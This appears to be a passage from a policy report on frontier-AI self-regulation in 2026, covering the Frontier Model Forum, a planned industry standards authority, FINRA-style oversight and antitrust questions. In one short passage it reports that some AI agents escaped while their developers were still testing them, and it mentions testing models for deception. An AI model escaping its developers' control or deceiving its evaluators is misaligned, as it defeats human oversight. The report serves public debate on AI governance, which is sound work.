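The Frontier Model Forum defends its work by pointing to its members' technical and operational expertise, and says that it provides public benefits and works with others across the field. The argument about expertise is strong. A government that wrote rules for testing frontier models without the companies' help would probably make some mistakes, and the endnotes to the US guidelines show how much officials rely on what developers publish. But this is an argument for consulting the Forum, and most of its critics could accept it without letting the Forum decide what is adequate.

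Speed is another common defence. At the conference in Singapore, the US national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, warned against leaving cybersecurity to international institutions that deliberate slowly, and said he preferred cooperation among "trusted and willing partners". He was defending cooperation between governments and companies in general, not the Forum. A fast process can also include a public official with a veto.

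At a G7 meeting in summer 2026, AI executives offered to share some oversight responsibilities with governments through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that the leaders should accept, provided that government and civil society took part and the results were enforceable. This compromise resembles the arrangement after Buncefield, where the companies kept their influence over technical details but couldn't approve their own work.

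Three of the Forum's six members have since agreed to something close to this. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a declaration in Paris with six other companies and the leaders of nine countries, including Britain and France. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise to comply with rigorous safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". They also accept oversight by those authorities and independent third-party evaluation, although a later passage limits the developers' support for outside evaluation to what is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

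The word "recognized" would allow a government to approve a standard that an industry body such as the Forum had written, much as HSE can recognise guidance from a trade federation. The declaration credits several earlier efforts, including the Seoul commitments and the September statement, but doesn't mention the Forum. Amazon, Google and Meta did not sign it.

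## The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan

Three of the Forum's four founders have spent much of 2026 planning a second organisation, which would set standards for testing frontier models and for the people who audit them. None of the three appears to have announced its launch by early December, and most public information about it comes from unnamed sources.

### Hassabis's proposal

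The idea came from Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. On July 14, 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called on the United States to create a standards body for frontier AI under federal oversight. He expected the industry to provide most of the money. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

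The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, whatever country it came from and whether or not its weights were open. Less capable models would be exempt.

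Hassabis wanted the body to update its tests regularly, perhaps every three months at first. Developers would initially help design the tests, but eventually the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. He also suggested the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

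Thirty days is short for some of this work. Teaching hundreds of novices to carry out a laboratory procedure would take longer, so the body would have to rely on quicker tests or get access to the model earlier. A review before release would also do little about agents that escape while their developer is still testing them, as some did in 2026.

According to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's proposal, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, who usually opposes tech regulation, thought it better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) likened his plan to the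 Federal Aviation Administration.

### How a federal plan became a private one

The White House seems to have taken the idea seriously. Within days, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for such a body and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would oversee it.

That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to unnamed sources cited by Stan. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the same account, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards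 body*, noted on September 14 that Zuckerberg had also reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body.

The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* cited people familiar with the matter who said the three companies had begun discussions before Amodei's September 12 essay calling for slower development. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

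OpenAI's confirmation is the strongest evidence that the plan exists. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported more specific claims from unnamed sources. They said that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and that it would have no government oversight. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

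### What the authority would do

The same unnamed sources, as 李 summarises them, described four functions:

- supporting tests by third parties before a developer deploys a model;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- turning the developers' earlier voluntary commitments into specific practices;
- deciding what qualifications independent auditors need.

Certifying auditors could make a real difference, because outside assessors' methods vary so much. A developer could then no longer hire a friendly consultant and call the result an independent audit, or at least not a certified one.

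The planners had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing for the US government, but some members of the working group thought CAISI had too few resources and wanted to add more tests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warned in July that a body that tested every leading model before release would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

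Membership was also undecided. The sources expected the first round of evaluations to leave out Meta and many open-source developers, although the authority's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks the authority would write.

Nobody has announced a budget. Hassabis expected companies to provide most of the money, and a body that three developers set up without the government would probably depend on them too. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this arrangement to credit ratings, where companies that sold bonds paid agencies to rate those bonds, and public trust in the ratings suffered badly in the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but that only money from outside the industry pay for writing the standards. That would be a big improvement on the Forum's finances, because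 a company that disliked a standard could stop paying for the equipment but could not defund the people who wrote the standard.

The people under discussion for the top jobs included Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI but also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The sources cautioned that the planners had not yet contacted some of these people and might have dropped others. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), another Chinese report, states that the companies had reportedly approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Krishnan was a partner at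 the venture capital firm a16z before he joined the White House.

A well-known chief executive would have more freedom than an unknown one, because a public resignation would embarrass the companies. But it matters more who could dismiss the chief executive, and the companies have not said how they would choose a board.

### How FINRA works

Stan reports that the companies based their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses people who work in the securities business, watches the markets for insider trading and resolves disputes. Its members fund it through fees, as the Forum's members do.

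The planned authority has little else in common with FINRA. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker it has barred can't avoid the ban by resigning and continuing elsewhere.

The SEC supervises FINRA closely. FINRA must submit its rule changes to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject most of them. A broker who thinks a penalty is unfair can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board must also have more public governors than industry ones, although the Council on Foreign Relations notes a worry that the public governors can acquire conflicts of interest over time.

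| | FINRA | The Forum | The planned authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokerages that deal with the public | Voluntary, for developers that meet its criteria | Undecided, and no law would require it |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry ones | One director from each member firm | Not announced |
| Money | Fees from members | Fees from members | Not announced, but probably from developers |
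| Main work | Rules, licences, market surveillance and discipline | Guidance, research grants and information sharing | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans | None announced | None announced |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | No published process | Not announced |
| Public supervisor | The SEC | None | None, according to unnamed sources |

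Despite these powers, FINRA has many critics. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. If compliance would cost a brokerage $20 million a year and it expects a $5 million fine every other year, it saves $17.5 million a year on average by breaking the rules.

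FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors, but it didn't label any in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms that bring securities cases, reviewed public records of complaints and disciplinary events and found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label. SLCG's clients may benefit from a harsh view of brokers, but anyone could check its count against the public records. Outsiders would have much more trouble finding out which AI developers an industry body had treated too gently, unless the body published its test results.

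### What a public supervisor adds

Suppose the planned authority requires developers to submit each frontier model for 30 days of testing, and one of its three founders expects its next model to fail. If federal law made membership compulsory, the founder would have to fix the model or keep it off the American market. Without such a law, the founder could resign and release the model anyway. If the three founders funded the authority equally, the resignation would also cut its income by a third.

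The authority's staff might set an easier pass mark to avoid losing a founder, and no official would have the power to reject it. A supervisor like the SEC could ask why the authority chose that mark, invite comments from biologists and rival developers, and send it back for revision.

A supervisor also protects companies from one another. If a small developer believed the authority had failed its model because three larger competitors wanted that model off the market, the developer would want to appeal to somebody who didn't work for those competitors.

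The SEC may not be the right supervisor for AI, since it knows far more about securities than about dangers such as viruses. Other federal agencies supervise industries under the same model. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees a self-regulatory body for futures traders, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees one for the electricity grid. Congress passed laws giving both agencies these roles. An executive order could have started an AI body, but compulsory membership would probably have needed a statute as well.

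### The competition dispute

Rivals and officials worry that the three companies could use a standards body to protect their lead. On September 13, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needed guardrails, but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

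Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chairman, was suspicious of Amodei's request for an antitrust exemption for the same reason. He warned that it could look like "moat digging", Fladgate reports. The Justice Department, which also enforces antitrust law, does not appear to have announced an inquiry into the plan.

Companies can usually agree on how to test a product without breaking antitrust law, but an agreement to slow down is much riskier. If three competitors agree to delay their next models by six months, customers wait longer for better products, and antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to supply less. Hassabis's organization could have coordinated this kind of slowdown, but with the federal government watching.

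Two Supreme Court cases about the New York Stock Exchange show why that matters. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had told its members to cut their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Texas broker who was not a member, and had refused to tell him why. The SEC had no power to review that decision, so the court let Silver sue under antitrust law, and he won. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), investors challenged the fixed commissions that the exchange's members charged. Price-fixing is normally one of the worst antitrust offences, but the court ruled for the exchange because the SEC had the power to supervise the commissions and had actively used it.

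A private AI authority would be closer to the exchange in Silver's case. If it told cloud companies not to host a model that had failed its tests, without giving the developer reasons or a hearing, the developer could well sue. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might therefore avoid giving the authority strong penalties even if they wanted it to have them.

The planned authority could get some antitrust protection without a new exemption. Under a 2004 law, standards organisations that notify the antitrust agencies of their work can limit their liability to the actual damage they cause, instead of three times that amount. To qualify, an organisation must have the five features that the White House expects of bodies that develop voluntary consensus standards, such as balance and an appeals process. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part, and it wouldn't cover an organisation that worked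 in secret and admitted only the three companies.

The companies have some good replies. Hassabis proposed that any organisation could join by building a good enough model, and that open-source developers should have representatives on the board. 李 also links to a September report in which Altman described monopoly as one of the two worst outcomes for AI, along with loss of control. If the first evaluations did leave out Meta and many open-source developers, the founders would be burdening themselves before most of their rivals, whereas an ordinary cartel would burden its rivals first. Gomez could still answer that the founders would decide when the burden spread to everyone else.

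The exemption for weaker models also addresses much of a later complaint from Sacks. In late November, he called Amodei's proposals for legislation "regulatory capture", because large developers could absorb fixed costs that smaller ones couldn't. He is right that fixed costs weigh more on smaller companies. A $20 million audit takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion a year, and 20% at a company with $100 million. But he was especially concerned about small custom models, which Hassabis would have exempted. That exemption carries its own risk. Safety advocates worry about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

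### The White House accord

On September 29, while the three companies were planning their authority, Trump signed a separate accord on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI, with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. According to NDTV Profit, he called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

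The accord has a wider membership than the planned authority, including two companies where support for the authority looks weakest. Meta and xAI both signed the accord, although Meta's chief executive had reportedly argued against a standards body and xAI has never joined the Forum. Amazon and Microsoft, both Forum members, were not among the six signatories. The accord could also create a role for the authority. If each company needs an external auditor, someone has to decide who is qualified, and setting those qualifications is one of the authority's planned functions.

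California may set standards before the authority does. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up two new laws, one of which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. On November 18, he published recommendations that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If California adopts them, the authority could still write technical tests for the state to use, but it would no longer decide what counts as a pass.

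The companies planning the authority don't claim that it would be enough alone. On November 30, Amodei suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. He also wanted the government to be able to block training or releases, and wrote that only a law could "ensure universal compliance". The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that both companies' leaders pointed to their own recent decisions to pause the testing or release of models that fell short on safety. The companies deserve credit for those decisions, but they made them voluntarily.

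### Why not use the Forum?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose first mandate is to identify best practices and support standards. Their plan for another body could mean that they think the Forum can't do the job, or that they want the two bodies to do different jobs.

The overlap between the planned authority and the Forum suggests that the companies, which helped found the Forum, see limits in it. Turning voluntary commitments into specific practices is very close to what the Forum's workstream on frontier frameworks was supposed to do, and the Forum already has its own definition of a frontier model. Hassabis didn't mention the Forum in his proposal. The companies would have had little reason to plan certified auditors and rules on reporting incidents if they had thought the Forum's guidance gave outsiders enough assurance.

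The case for dividing the work between the Forum and the authority is that a trade association makes a poor examiner. Companies may be more willing to tell the Forum about a new jailbreak if the Forum can't fail their models. The Forum could keep sharing information about threats and writing early guidance, and the authority could turn the best of that guidance into tests. But the companies have not published any such arrangement, and neither body has announced penalties, so the difference between them may be smaller than the FINRA comparison suggests.

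A more practical explanation may be that a new organisation would let Google, OpenAI and Anthropic go ahead without Meta's agreement. Meta has a seat on the Forum's board, and its chief executive reportedly opposed a standards body. If the board works by consensus, Meta could have stopped the Forum from becoming one. This is an inference from the Forum's structure, and nobody involved has confirmed it.

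According to 李's summary, an unnamed person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical of the new plan and warned that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another institution, which doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Given the Forum's missing advisory board, outsiders have good reason to wait for the authority's rules on membership, money and penalties before giving it credit for them.
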